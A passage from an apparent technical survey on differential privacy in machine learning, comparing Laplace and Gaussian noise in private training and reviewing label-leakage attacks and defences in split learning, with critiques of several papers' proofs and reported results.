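No clipped gradient can equal the list, because the list's ℓ2 norm exceeds the clipping threshold C. Its squared norm is 1.17C² for two coordinates, 3.5C² for 26,000 and 4.5C² for a million. The method therefore tends to add more noise than necessary, especially in larger models. Mohammady and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend Lap2 mainly for small and medium-sized networks.

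In experiments, they compared three methods at the same stated ε. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, to classify film reviews (SST-2) and to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). They also fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and trained a small image network from scratch on MNIST.

| Task | ε | Gaussian | Laplace, ℓ1 clipping | Lap2 |
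|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, SST-2 | 0.54 | 87.16% | 48.97% | 87.88% |
| RoBERTa-base, SST-2 | 1.16 | 89.65% | 50.21% | 83.32% |
| RoBERTa-base, QNLI | 0.52 | 80.41% | 49.97% | 60.87% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 96.90% | 47.04% | 98.18% |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.88 | 96.08% | 16.44% | 93.29% |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.13 | 87.44% | 10.40% | 78.96% |

Laplace noise with ℓ1 clipping did no better than guessing on the two language tasks, as expected from the geometry. Lap2 recovered most of the lost performance. Gaussian noise outperformed Lap2 in every run on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, but Lap2 did better on all five measures of text quality when DistilGPT-2 was fine-tuned to write descriptions from tables.

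Lap2's wins are hard to attribute to the Laplace noise itself. The accountant overstates the required noise most for the largest models, yet Lap2 did best on those models. Lap2's accuracy on SST-2 also fell from 87.88% to 83.32% when ε rose from 0.54 to 1.16, although a higher ε allows less noise. Differences in tuning or chance variation between runs could explain both patterns, and the accuracy figures have no measure of spread.

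### One coin flip for the whole example

Lap2's privacy proof has a gap in how it handles random batches. The appendix derives the moment for a single coordinate, assuming the example enters the batch with probability q. The method then adds the logarithms of these moments over the coordinates, as if each coordinate were a separate release. A footnote compares this to composition over training steps, which draw separate batches. But the coordinates of an example's gradient share a single draw, so either all of them enter the sum or none do.

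The second moment shows the difference. For coordinate i, let rᵢ be the density of the noisy output when the example is in the batch, divided by its density when the example is absent. Averaged over outputs without the example, rᵢ is 1. Write the average of rᵢ² as 1 + vᵢ, where vᵢ is positive if the coordinate changes at all. For two coordinates, the second moments are

separate draws: (1 + q²v₁)(1 + q²v₂) = 1 + q²(v₁ + v₂) + q⁴v₁v₂

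one draw: 1 + q²((1 + v₁)(1 + v₂) − 1) = 1 + q²(v₁ + v₂ + v₁v₂).

The second line describes the real algorithm and is larger than the first by (q² − q⁴)·v₁v₂, so the two are equal only if q is 0 or 1. The difference arises because the coordinates shift together with one draw, so each one strengthens the evidence from the other.

The slack in the majorising list does not always make up for this. The formula in the appendix gives v = (2e^(x/b) + e^(−2x/b))/3 − 1 for a coordinate that changes by x. Suppose b = C = 1 and the gradient is split evenly between two coordinates, with about 0.71 in each. The true second moment exceeds 1 by 1.054q². Adding the separate moments gives 0.866q², and using the majorising list (1 and 0.41) raises the total to 1.012q², which is still 4% too low. The theorem is therefore false as stated. If the noise scale is 2, the list gives 0.262q², which is enough to bound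 the true value of 0.240q².

The MNIST settings are a realistic case: 26,000 parameters, q = 0.0043, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 5,860 updates. We again set the noise scale equal to the clipping threshold.

| Number of updates | ε from Lap2's formula | True ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | at least 0.068 |
| 5,860 | 2.66 | at most 1.97 |

For a single update, Lap2's formula understates ε by almost a factor of three for an example whose gradient is spread evenly over all the parameters. Over the full run, the formula overstates ε. The results differ because the best bounds come from moments of different orders. For one update, the accountant uses a moment of order about 400, and the shared draw has a very large effect at high orders. Already at order 16, the logarithm of the true moment is at least 32, while Lap2's sum is about 0.007. For the full run, the best moment has an order of about 8, where the slack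 in the list is larger than the gap. By the same calculation, the ε values reported for MNIST, from 0.13 to 3.42, hold, but the largest has almost no margin.

A simpler argument avoids the problem. Each coordinate on its own satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter |xᵢ|/b, and a standard inequality then limits the average of rᵢᵏ to exp(k(k−1)xᵢ²/(2b²)). Multiplying over the coordinates gives

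exp( k(k−1)·‖x‖₂² / (2b²) ),

which is exactly the value for Gaussian noise with standard deviation b. Only then does the random draw come in, once for the whole vector. Any moments accountant for Gaussian noise therefore also covers Laplace noise of scale b, whatever the number of parameters, and this is how the table arrives at 1.97. But the Laplace noise has twice the variance for the same stated ε, so under this accounting it has no advantage that could explain the wins on RoBERTa.

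Another problem with the published pseudocode is that it adds the noise to the batch average, although the accountant chooses the noise scale for the sum, which can change by up to C. Following the pseudocode literally on MNIST, with about 258 examples per batch, would add about 258 times too much noise. The reported accuracies suggest that the experiments did not add this much noise.

### The ℓ2 mechanism

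The distribution of independent Laplace noise depends on the choice of coordinate axes, because its density depends on the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 mechanism instead uses noise z with a density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/s), where s is the scale, so the density depends only on the Euclidean length of z. To sample z, a program picks a uniformly random direction and draws the length from a gamma distribution with mean d·s.

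The triangle-inequality proof for the Laplace mechanism works here too, with the ℓ2 norm in place of the ℓ1 norm, and gives pure differential privacy with ε = Δ₂/s. The formula has no factor of √d, but the noise still grows with the dimension, because its variance in each coordinate is (d + 1)s². For a million parameters with ε = 1 and Δ₂ = 1, the standard deviation per coordinate is 1,000, compared with 1,414 for independent Laplace noise. Under pure privacy, changing the shape of the noise therefore reduces its standard deviation by less than a third.

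The ℓ2 mechanism helps more under an approximate guarantee. In *Approximate Differential Privacy of the ℓ2 Mechanism*, Joseph, Kulesza and Yu (2025) found that it gives lower error than either Laplace or Gaussian noise over a range of privacy parameters. With one coordinate it is identical to the Laplace mechanism, and as the number of coordinates grows its error approaches that of Gaussian noise. In high dimensions the length of the noise vector hardly varies (by about 0.1% for a million coordinates), so the noise lies close to a sphere, as high-dimensional Gaussian noise does, and an observer can barely tell the two apart.

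### Why Gaussian noise is hard to beat in high dimensions

Wei and colleagues prove that this convergence reflects a general limit. For a given ε, ℓ2 sensitivity and target δ, there is a smallest Gaussian variance that meets the target. As the number of dimensions grows, the δ of any other noise distribution with the same mean squared error cannot converge to a value below the Gaussian one.

The proof starts by rotating the noise at random. Rotation leaves the mean squared error unchanged and cannot weaken the guarantee for the worst direction, so the proof only needs to cover noise with the same distribution in every direction. Such noise has a random length R and an independent random direction. In high dimensions, a single coordinate of a random direction is almost exactly normal. Noise of length R therefore hides a change about as well as Gaussian noise with variance R²/d in each coordinate,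 and the overall δ is at least the Gaussian δ averaged over R.

Varying the length of the noise does not help, because the Gaussian δ is a convex function of the variance in the relevant range. A cut in variance raises δ by more than an equal increase lowers it, so averaging over different lengths gives a δ at least as high as a fixed length does. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise has a nearly fixed length.

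Wei and colleagues attach several conditions to the result:

- δ must lie below a threshold that depends on ε. Numerical checks put this threshold at 0.65 or more for ε = 1 and at 0.29 or more for ε = 8, so every sensible δ qualifies.
- The noise must not depend on the data, and the mechanism must simply add it to the true value.
- The comparison is for one release, with accuracy measured by mean squared error and a change that may point in any direction.
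- δ stays fixed while the number of dimensions grows. The theorem does not cover pure privacy, where δ is 0.

The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't show how close Gaussian noise is to optimal for a particular model. Wei and colleagues studied a family of noise distributions with a random direction and an adjustable distribution of lengths, which includes both Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 mechanism. In low dimensions, at ε = 0.1, they found members of this family with mean squared error up to 15% lower than the better of those two.

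They searched for the δ that gave the greatest advantage, and the advantage shrank quickly as they added dimensions. They present the result as proof that better noise exists, but do not recommend replacing Gaussian noise in general. Lower error in one release also may not make a trained model more accurate. An earlier claim that "rank-one" Gaussian noise gives a tenfold improvement rests on a faulty proof.

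### Pure privacy for a whole training run

Pure privacy has a second disadvantage in training: the total ε is the sum of the ε values of all the steps. Lin and colleagues analyse gradient descent with Laplace noise in which every step uses all n records. With T steps and a total budget of ε, each step gets ε/T, so the noise scale grows in proportion to T. Taking more steps brings the model closer to the minimum but makes each step noisier.

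For convex losses whose gradients have a bounded ℓ2 norm, the best number of steps is about nε/d. The average training loss is then about √(d/(nε)) above the minimum, ignoring constants. With n = 100,000 records, d = 100 parameters and ε = 1, this means 1,000 steps and an excess of 0.032. The lowest achievable excess under pure privacy is d/(nε), or 0.001 in this example. The sampling method of Bassily and colleagues reaches it, but extremely slowly.

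Purification, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, reaches the same accuracy much faster. It runs ordinary DP-SGD with Gaussian noise and a very small δ, and then post-processes the final weights in two steps:

1. With a small probability ω, replace the weights with a uniformly random point from a bounded region that contains all possible weights.
2. Add a little Laplace noise to every weight.

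The result satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε + ε′, where ε′ depends on the amount of Laplace noise. The proof starts from an equivalent form of the approximate guarantee. For any two neighbouring datasets, the output distributions of DP-SGD each differ by a probability of at most δ/(e^ε + 1) from a pair that would satisfy pure privacy. However, that probability may fall on revealing outputs far from where the pure pair would place it.

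The random replacement spreads some probability over the whole region, so every small ball contains some. If δ is small enough, we can swap the misplaced probability with probability from nearby balls without moving any of it farther than a short distance Δ. Laplace noise scaled to Δ then hides the move, just as it hides a change in a function's value.

A ball of radius Δ in d dimensions has a volume proportional to Δᵈ, so δ must shrink exponentially with the number of parameters. For DP-SGD with weights in a ball of diameter R, Lin and colleagues set ω = 1/n² and

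δ = (2/n²) / (16·R·d·n²)ᵈ.

With 100 parameters, 100,000 records and R = 1, δ is about 10⁻¹³³⁰. Gaussian noise can still be used because its scale grows only with the square root of ln(1/δ), so it has to be about 16 times larger than at δ = 10⁻⁵. The table compares the methods for this example, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method under pure privacy | Excess loss | Excess in the example | Order of running time in the example |
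|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent with Laplace noise | √(d/(nε)) | 0.032 | 10¹⁰ |
| Purified DP-SGD | d/(nε) | 0.001 | 10¹⁰ |
| Sampling the weights (Bassily and colleagues) | d/(nε) | 0.001 | 10²⁶ |

For a million parameters and the same 100,000 records, the Gaussian noise would have to be about 1,850 times larger than at δ = 10⁻⁵. The bound d/(nε) would be 10, which is too large to be useful. Lin and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

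Their analysis also assumes a fixed limit on every gradient. In linear regression, for example, no such limit exists if the features can be arbitrarily large. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, assumes only that the k-th moment of the gradient norm is finite, for some k of at least 2. The best achievable excess loss on new data is then, up to logarithmic factors,

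G_k·D·(d/(nε))^(1 − 1/k) + G₂·D/√n,

where D is the diameter of the region of allowed weights and G_k measures the typical size of the gradients through their k-th moment. The second term is the error that remains even without privacy. In the example with 100 parameters, the factor (d/(nε))^(1 − 1/k) is 0.032 for k = 2 and 0.0056 for k = 4, and it approaches 0.001 as k grows. The heavier the tails of the gradient distribution, the more pure privacy costs.

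Noisy clipped gradients cannot reach this rate under pure privacy, again because the losses of the steps add up in full. Lowy therefore changes the loss function instead of clipping its gradients. The replacement, called a Lipschitz extension, is

f_C(w) = the smallest value of f(y) + C·‖w − y‖₂ over all allowed weights y.

The new loss never rises faster than C per unit of distance, and it stays convex if f is convex. The algorithm adds a term that penalises distance from a reference point, then minimises the sum to high precision without using noise. One record can move this minimum only a limited distance, so adding a single draw of ℓ2-mechanism noise to the weights makes them private.

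Replacing the loss introduces a bias that grows with the size of the search region. The algorithm therefore draws a ball around the noisy weights, restricts the search to that ball and repeats the procedure. The ball shrinks so fast that the number of rounds grows only like log log D. Each round gets a share of the privacy budget, and the shares add up to at most ε.

Lowy considers this direct method tighter and less cumbersome than one that uses purification. The direct method runs in polynomial time with high probability, and always does so for some common losses, such as the absolute error on a ball or polytope. But it requires a convex loss, which rules out deep networks.

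## Mixing two candidate gradients to hide a label

If only the label is secret, Laplace noise can work even in a model with a billion parameters. The features are known, so a yes/no label leaves two possible gradients, and one random number is enough to hide which is the true one. The method comes from split learning, in which one company holds the features and another holds the labels. Ordinary split learning sends a separate gradient for each example to the company with the features, which is not supposed to learn the labels.

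### How a returned gradient reveals a label

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, describe a media platform that shows advertisements for a shop. The platform knows what its users read and watch, and the shop knows who bought something. They want to train one model that predicts purchases, without exchanging their data. A cryptographic protocol first matches their records, so both know which rows belong to the same user. They then cut a neural network in two. The platform, or feature party, runs the lower layers, and the shop, or label party, runs the upper ones. Each training step goes as follows:

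1. The feature party computes the output z of its last layer for every example in a batch and sends it to the label party.
2. The label party runs its own layers on z, obtains a predicted probability p that y = 1, and computes the loss.
3. The label party returns the gradient of the loss with respect to z, one vector per example.
4. Both parties update their own layers.

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the returned gradient is

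g = (p − y)·∇h(z),

where h is the network's raw score before its conversion into a probability. Suppose p = 0.1. A user who bought nothing produces the gradient 0.1·∇h(z), and a buyer produces −0.9·∇h(z), which is nine times as long and points the opposite way.

Li and colleagues turn these two differences into attacks. One ranks examples by the length of their gradients, which works when buyers are rare and the model usually gives them a low probability of buying. The other compares gradient directions, because gradients form acute angles within a class and obtuse angles between classes. Li and colleagues score each attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random buyer above a random non-buyer, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means complete leakage. On Criteo, a dataset of online advertisements, the length attack's AUC stayed above 0.9, and the direction attack, given one buyer's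 gradient for comparison, reached 1.

Labels with more than two classes can leak as easily. If the label party's model is only a softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, the gradient's only negative entry is at the true class. *LEA* (2026) notes that locating this entry recovers the labels with up to 100% accuracy.

Deeper upper networks hide the sign but not the label. In *ExPLoit* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2021), the feature party creates a substitute for the upper layers and guesses a label for every example, then adjusts both until they reproduce the gradients received in training. The attack also pushes the guessed labels as a whole towards the expected class frequencies, and each guess towards a single class. On CIFAR-10, it sorted 99.96% of the examples into the right groups after ten passes through the data, although it could not identify which class each group represented.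 On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 30.65% after one pass to 94.38% after ten, but dropped to 65.74% when the label party held more of the network.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* that attacks which only sort gradients by class often do little better than chance, even on MNIST. Kariyappa and Qureshi reached 99.72% on the same dataset with their substitute model, so the weak results reflect the limits of simple sorting more than a lack of label information in the gradients.

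### GradPerturb

Li and colleagues thought differential privacy did not apply here, because the feature party already knows which examples are in each batch and needs a separate gradient for each one. Their objection holds for hiding whether a person took part, but not for label differential privacy, where neighbouring datasets contain the same people and differ in one label.

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Label Protection in Split Learning*, use this definition. They begin with an attacker who knows the label party's model and can therefore compute both candidate gradients, g₀ for y = 0 and g₁ for y = 1. The attacker picks the candidate closer to the vector received. If the label party returns g̃ = g_y + R, where R is noise, the choice depends on the sign of

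‖g̃ − g₀‖² − ‖g̃ − g₁‖² = ⟨g₁ − g₀, g_y − g_{1−y}⟩ + 2⟨g₁ − g₀, R⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product. R appears only through its component along g₁ − g₀. Noise in any other direction disturbs training without confusing this attacker. With equal noise in each of 128 coordinates, 127/128 of the squared noise lies in those other directions.

GradPerturb, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, puts all the noise on the line through the two candidates:

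g̃ = g_y + u·(g_{1−y} − g_y), where u is a Laplace variable of scale 1/ε.

At u = 0 the result is the true gradient, and at u = 1 it is the gradient for the wrong label. Values between 0 and 1 mix the two, and values outside that range extrapolate past one of them.

The same formula works for gradients with respect to a model's parameters. The hospital patient from earlier has g₁ = (−0.15, 0.24, −0.30) and g₀ = (0.35, −0.56, 0.70). If the true label is 1 and u is 0.4, GradPerturb returns (0.05, −0.08, 0.10). At ε = 1, its expected squared error for this patient is 2·‖g₁ − g₀‖₂² = 3.8. Adding independent Laplace noise of scale 2.3 to each coordinate gives an expected squared error of 31.7. When the difference between g₁ and g₀ is spread evenly over d coordinates, the error from independent noise is d² times larger than GradPerturb's.

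GradPerturb also needs no clipping, because the noise it adds is proportional to the length of the difference g₁ − g₀. This length doesn't reveal the label, since it is the same for both labels.

### The privacy proof

The proof has three steps.

We first add noise to the label y instead of the gradient. Let x = y + r, where r is a Laplace variable of scale 1/ε. Changing the label changes y by 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and the noisy label x satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε.

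Second, turn the noisy label into a vector with the function

m(x) = x·g₁ + (1 − x)·g₀.

This is post-processing, so m(x) has the same guarantee.

Third, compare m(x) with the output of GradPerturb. Substituting x = y + r gives

- for y = 0: m(x) = g₀ + r·(g₁ − g₀)
- for y = 1: m(x) = g₁ − r·(g₀ − g₁).

The first line is GradPerturb with u = r, and the second is GradPerturb with u = −r. Laplace noise is symmetric, so r and −r have the same distribution. GradPerturb and m(x) therefore have the same distribution for either label, which completes the proof.

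The symmetry is essential. If u could only be positive, x would equal u for a label of 0 and 1 − u for a label of 1. A value of x above 1 would then prove that the label is 0.

Yang and colleagues also test a discrete version, in which u is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) and 0 otherwise. When u is 1, it returns the gradient for the wrong label, so it amounts to randomised response on the label. A direct calculation that does not need symmetry shows that it satisfies the same guarantee.

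### Where the candidate gradients come from

The proof assumes that g₀ and g₁ are fixed. In training, both depend on the label party's current weights, which depend on earlier labels. This assumption still holds if, given all the earlier messages and updates, the two candidates are the same on both neighbouring datasets.

It fails if the label party updates its own layers with the true labels. Suppose its model is a single layer with weights w and score w·z, and that it trains on one example at a time. The returned gradient is then a multiple of w, and GradPerturb changes the multiple but not the line it lies on. After an example with label y, an unprotected update gives

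w_new = w − η(p − y)z.

The next returned gradient is a multiple of w_new. An observer who knows w, z, η and p can compute w_new for both possible labels and see which one is parallel to this gradient. Unless z is parallel to w, this reveals y with certainty, however large the noise was.

TPSL (Transcript Private Split Learning), Yang and colleagues' full training algorithm, prevents this by also using GradPerturb for the label party's own updates. Its guarantee covers the messages between the parties and all model updates, so it holds even against an observer who sees the label party's weights.

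Labels can also enter the candidates through class weights. Many programs multiply the loss on rare cases by a factor computed from the number of positive labels. Changing one label changes that factor, which changes g₁ for every example, so the proof no longer applies. A weight based on public figures avoids this problem.

### Training on a noisy label

With cross-entropy loss, GradPerturb is the same as ordinary training on a noisy label. For a label x, the loss is

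−x·ln p − (1 − x)·ln(1 − p),

and its gradient with respect to z is (p − x)·∇h(z). Mixing the two candidates gives the same result:

x·(p − 1)·∇h(z) + (1 − x)·p·∇h(z) = (p − x)·∇h(z).

In the patient example, u = 0.4 and y = 1 correspond to a noisy label of 0.6. With p = 0.7, the gradient is 0.1·(0.5, −0.8, 1), the same vector as above. The label party could therefore add noise to its labels once, before training, and leave the gradient code unchanged.

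The label party could even give the noisy labels to the feature party, which could then train the whole model alone. But Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that the feature party would then own the entire model, whereas in split learning each party keeps its part.

At ε = 1, 68% of the noisy labels lie outside the range from 0 to 1. If a label is 1.8, for example, the gradient of the loss pushes p upwards however high it already is, so training on this example alone would drive p towards 1. The noise averages out across similar examples, so the mean of 10,000 noisy labels has a noise standard deviation of only 0.014. But a large network that can fit each example separately may drive many of its predictions towards 0 or 1.

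The equivalence also holds for squared error, whose gradient is linear in the label. This suggests a version for regression, where adding Laplace noise of scale (b − a)/ε to labels between a and b gives the same guarantee. *Label Inference Attack against Split Learning under Regression Setting* (2023) shows that returned gradients can reveal numerical labels such as house prices, and that adding noise to the gradients weakens the attack but also makes the model less accurate. *Defending Label Inference Attacks in Split Learning under Regression Setting* (2023) describes a more specialised defence that protected labels better than simple noise, but the version with the strongest protection also greatly reduced accuracy.

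### More than two classes

With k classes, the label party computes k candidate gradients g₀, …, g_{k−1} and returns

g̃ = g_y + Σᵢ uᵢ·gᵢ,

where the uᵢ are independent Laplace variables of scale 2/ε. The proof is the same as before, with a one-hot label in place of the number 0 or 1. Changing the class changes two entries of the one-hot vector, which is why the scale doubles.

Yang and colleagues rewrite this sum to show the noise along each difference gᵢ − g_y, but they get a sign wrong. The correct expansion is

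g̃ = (1 + Σᵢ uᵢ)·g_y + Σ_{i≠y} uᵢ·(gᵢ − g_y).

The paper's expansion subtracts the uᵢ of the other classes in the coefficient of g_y instead of adding them. For example, with two classes, y = 0, u₀ = 0 and u₁ = 1, the output is g₀ + g₁, but the expansion gives g₁ − g₀. The error does not affect the privacy proof, which never uses the expansion.

The corrected formula shows a weakness of the method, because part of the noise rescales the true gradient at random. With ten classes and ε = 1, the scaling factor 1 + Σᵢ uᵢ has a standard deviation of 8.9, so the true gradient often enters with the wrong sign. The entries of a one-hot label sum to 1, so the label party can correct this by subtracting the same amount from every entry of the noisy label to make them sum to 1 again. This is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, and it leaves noise only along the differences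 between candidate gradients.

The discrete version for k classes keeps the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the other classes at random. With ten classes and ε = 1, it keeps the true label 23% of the time.

### The best possible guess

An observer who knows g₀ and g₁ can undo the mixing. If the two candidates differ, the noisy label is

x = ⟨g̃ − g₀, g₁ − g₀⟩ / ‖g₁ − g₀‖₂².

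However many coordinates the returned vector has, it therefore contains exactly as much information about the label as the single number x, unless the two candidate gradients are equal, in which case it contains no information about the label.

When both labels are equally likely beforehand, the best guess is 1 if x exceeds ½ and 0 otherwise. For a true label of 0, this fails when the noise exceeds ½, which has probability ½·e^(−ε/2). By symmetry, the same holds for a true label of 1. The guess therefore succeeds with probability

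1 − ½·e^(−ε/2),

which is 0.697 at ε = 1. Choosing the nearer candidate gradient leads to the same guess, so the attack that inspired GradPerturb is also the best one against it.

Real labels are rarely balanced. In the version of Criteo that Kariyappa and Qureshi use, about 10% of clicks lead to a purchase. At ε = 1, seeing the noisy gradient can raise an observer's estimate of the probability of a purchase from 10% to at most 23%. With no other information about the label, the observer should therefore guess "no purchase" whatever the gradient is.

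Yang and colleagues report an AUC for this attack on Criteo and on Avazu, another advertising dataset. The attack produces only a yes/no guess, so its AUC equals its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two classes. The reported scores can therefore be compared directly with the formula. For the discrete version, the expected score is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the probability that the label stays unchanged.

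| Noise | ε | Expected score | Avazu | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.1 | 0.5244 | 0.5237 | 0.5236 |
| Laplace | 1 | 0.6967 | 0.6961 | 0.6964 |
| Laplace | 10 | 0.9966 | 0.9622 | 0.9965 |
| Discrete | 0.1 | 0.5250 | 0.5274 | 0.5258 |
| Discrete | 1 | 0.7311 | 0.7789 | 0.7310 |
| Discrete | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

Most scores match closely, but two on Avazu do not. For Laplace noise at ε = 10, the published table gives 0.9622 for this attack and puts the expected value, 0.9966, in the last column, under a clustering attack. The two entries are probably swapped. Swapping them back would also bring the clustering attack's score close to the length attack's 0.9640, and those two attacks differ by about 0.01 or less in every other row.

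The discrete score of 0.7789 at ε = 1 is harder to explain, because no attack on a mechanism with ε = 1 can have a balanced accuracy above 0.7311. A score of 0.7789 would require an ε of at least 1.26. Chance is an unlikely cause in a dataset with millions of examples. The length attack in the same row scored 0.4806, compared with 0.7317 on Criteo, so although the proof is sound, something may have gone wrong in that run or its reporting.

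The yes/no guess slightly understates the leakage. An attacker who ranks examples by x, without first rounding it to a guess, reaches an AUC of 0.724 at ε = 1. Judged by the best ranking, the Laplace version leaks almost as much as the discrete one, whose maximum AUC is 0.731.

Yang and colleagues stress that weaker attacks can give false reassurance. With Laplace noise at ε = 1 on Avazu, the length attack scored 0.58, although a stronger attack on the same gradients can score 0.70.

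### Accuracy on Avazu and Criteo

In the experiments, each party held two layers of 128 units, and the feature party also held the layer that turns the input features into vectors. Yang and colleagues compared both versions of GradPerturb with Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. They give no ε for the Gaussian runs, because Gaussian noise cannot satisfy pure differential privacy. The table shows the test AUC, where higher is better. Without noise, the model reached 0.7523 on Avazu.

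| Dataset and noise level | Laplace | Discrete | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avazu, high noise (ε = 0.1) | 0.6689 | 0.6293 | 0.6657 |
| Avazu, medium noise (ε = 1) | 0.7416 | 0.7342 | 0.7384 |
| Avazu, low noise (ε = 10) | 0.7518 | 0.7523 | 0.7522 |
| Criteo, high noise (ε = 0.1) | 0.7095 | 0.6037 | 0.6614 |
| Criteo, medium noise (ε = 1) | 0.7639 | 0.7497 | 0.7550 |
| Criteo, low noise (ε = 10) | 0.7784 | 0.7792 | 0.7786 |

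At ε = 1, Laplace noise reduces the test AUC on Avazu by only 1.4%. The comparison with Gaussian noise is fair mainly at the high noise level, where the attack scores are nearly equal. At that level, Laplace noise does about as well as Gaussian noise on Avazu and clearly better on Criteo. At the medium level, the Gaussian runs were less accurate but also leaked less, with attack scores of about 0.64, compared with 0.70 for Laplace noise.

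Yang and colleagues conclude from the similar trade-offs that noise along g₁ − g₀ is sufficient, but their experiment may not test this. They added the noise near the end of the network, and in their formulas the noisy quantity is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, which is a single number for a yes/no label. A single number has only one direction, so Gaussian noise had no other directions to spread into. A real test would add the noise to the gradient with respect to z, which has 128 coordinates.

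They attribute the weaker results of the discrete version to bias, since flipping labels changes the average gradient. At ε = 1, the average reported label is 0.27 for a true 0 and 0.73 for a true 1. This moves the optimal predictions closer together but keeps them in the same order, and AUC depends only on the order. The smaller gap between the two averages may matter more. At ε = 0.1, the gap is only 5% of its original size, so a model with the same learning rate learns much more slowly from each example.

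Rescaling the flipped labels would remove both problems. At ε = 1, the label party would replace a reported 0 with −0.58 and a reported 1 with 1.58, so that the average equals the true label. The variance of this corrected label is 0.92, compared with 2 for Laplace noise. The experiments do not test this correction, so they do not show that Laplace noise is the better choice for yes/no labels.

### Shared noise and stored noise

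The label party uses each label twice in a step, once to compute the gradient it returns and once to update its own layers. In the basic form of TPSL, GradPerturb draws separate noise for each use. An observer who sees both results has two independent noisy copies of the same label, so by composition the guarantee is 2ε. At ε = 1, the second copy raises the success rate of the best guess from 69.7% to 72.4%.

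Using the same noise draw for both gradients restores the ε privacy guarantee. The label party applies GradPerturb to the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, then uses the chain rule to compute both gradients from that one noisy value. Everything computed after the noise is added is post-processing, which doesn't weaken the guarantee. In terms of noisy labels, both gradients come from the same x.

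The privacy loss also does not grow with the number of batches if training uses each example once, because each person's label enters only one batch and influences later batches only through updates that already contain the noise.

When training runs for several epochs, or passes through the data, drawing fresh noise in each epoch gives the observer a new noisy copy of every label. After 100 epochs at ε = 1 each, an observer who averages the copies guesses more than 99.9% of the labels correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore have the label party store the random number u for each example and reuse it whenever the example returns.

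They state without a detailed proof that this keeps the guarantee, but the argument is short. Suppose x = y + r is drawn once for each example before training starts. Each x satisfies ε-differential privacy, and changing one person's label changes only one x. The candidate gradients change from epoch to epoch, but the label party computes them from the features, public settings and earlier noisy results. The run is therefore post-processing of the noisy labels and satisfies ε-differential privacy for any number of epochs.

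If the noise is stored, the label party must keep u secret, because anyone who has both u and the returned gradient can work out the label. Storing x and deleting u is safer. Stored noise also no longer averages out over epochs, so a network that fits its training data closely will learn the noisy labels.

The guarantee covers one label, so it is weaker for a user who appears in several rows.

### Other defences and their proofs

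Marvell, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, also concentrates noise along a difference, but between the average gradients of the two classes. It comes with a theorem about attack scores instead of a differential privacy guarantee. Let K measure how far apart the noisy gradient distributions of the two classes are, as the sum of their two Kullback–Leibler divergences. If K is below 4, no way of ranking the gradients has an AUC above

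½ + √K/2 − K/8.

For K = 0.1, the limit is 0.65. Marvell chooses the noise by assuming that the original gradients of each class are normally distributed, so the true K may be larger than intended. The limit is also an average over examples and applies to an attacker with no separate information about each one. A person with an unusual gradient may have less protection.

In tests on skin cancer images, Marvell reduced the direction attack's score to about 0.6, while even large amounts of equal noise in every direction left it above 0.9. Ordinary Gaussian noise also performs poorly against the substitute-model attack of Kariyappa and Qureshi. On MNIST, it cut the attack's accuracy by 77% and test accuracy by 4%, but on CIFAR-10 a similar reduction in the attack's accuracy lowered test accuracy by 38%.

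*ProjPert* (2024) starts with a required level of privacy and searches for the perturbation that harms the model least. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that this harm is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the perturbation moves the distribution of the gradients. One of *ProjPert*'s two methods finds the optimum by binary search. The other approximates it with almost no extra running time and has a proven bound on how far its result can be from the optimum.

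The survey also describes a design with two upper models. The label party trains one on randomly flipped labels and returns only that model's gradients. It trains the other on the true labels to make better predictions. Randomised response protects the labels in the returned gradients but does not protect the second model, so the label party may leak labels if it publishes that model's predictions.

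*LADSG* (2025) distinguishes label leakage through gradients from leakage through the model, in which an attacker uses what the feature party's own layers have learned. TPSL limits both, because those layers learn about the labels only through noisy gradients. But it does not stop the feature party from using a few labelled examples from elsewhere to predict labels from the features.

Liu and colleagues argue that such attacks succeed only because features and labels happen to align well, but a rescaled score makes their evidence look stronger than it is. On MNIST, an attack with some labelled examples identified the digit with 93.90% accuracy, but scored 18.66% when the label was whether the digit was odd or even. They calculated the second score by dividing the accuracy by the 50% expected from guessing and multiplying by 10%, so even a perfect attack would score only 20%. Before rescaling,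 the accuracy was 93.3%, almost the same as for identifying the digit.

Their own defence gives the label party more layers and has no privacy guarantee. Moving the cut by three layers lowered this attack's accuracy from 83.94% to 64.53% on photographs of house numbers, but only from 96.46% to 93.90% on MNIST.

### Gradient Mirage and language models

When a language model is fine-tuned, the label at each position is the next token, so recovering the labels means recovering the private text. In *Gradient Mirage*, Miao, Mao and colleagues (2026) study a client that keeps the bottom and top layers of a model and runs the layers in between on a rented server. The server knows the public weights from which fine-tuning started. It uses them in place of the client's top layers and searches for the text that would produce the gradients it receives. Without a defence, this attack recovered nearly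 all of the text in experiments on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Gradient Mirage changes the returned gradient in three ways:

- It computes the gradient from only some of the tokens, while the client's top layers still learn from all of them.
- It multiplies each token's loss by a random factor between 1,500 and 2,000.
- It randomises the direction of the gradient and keeps its length.

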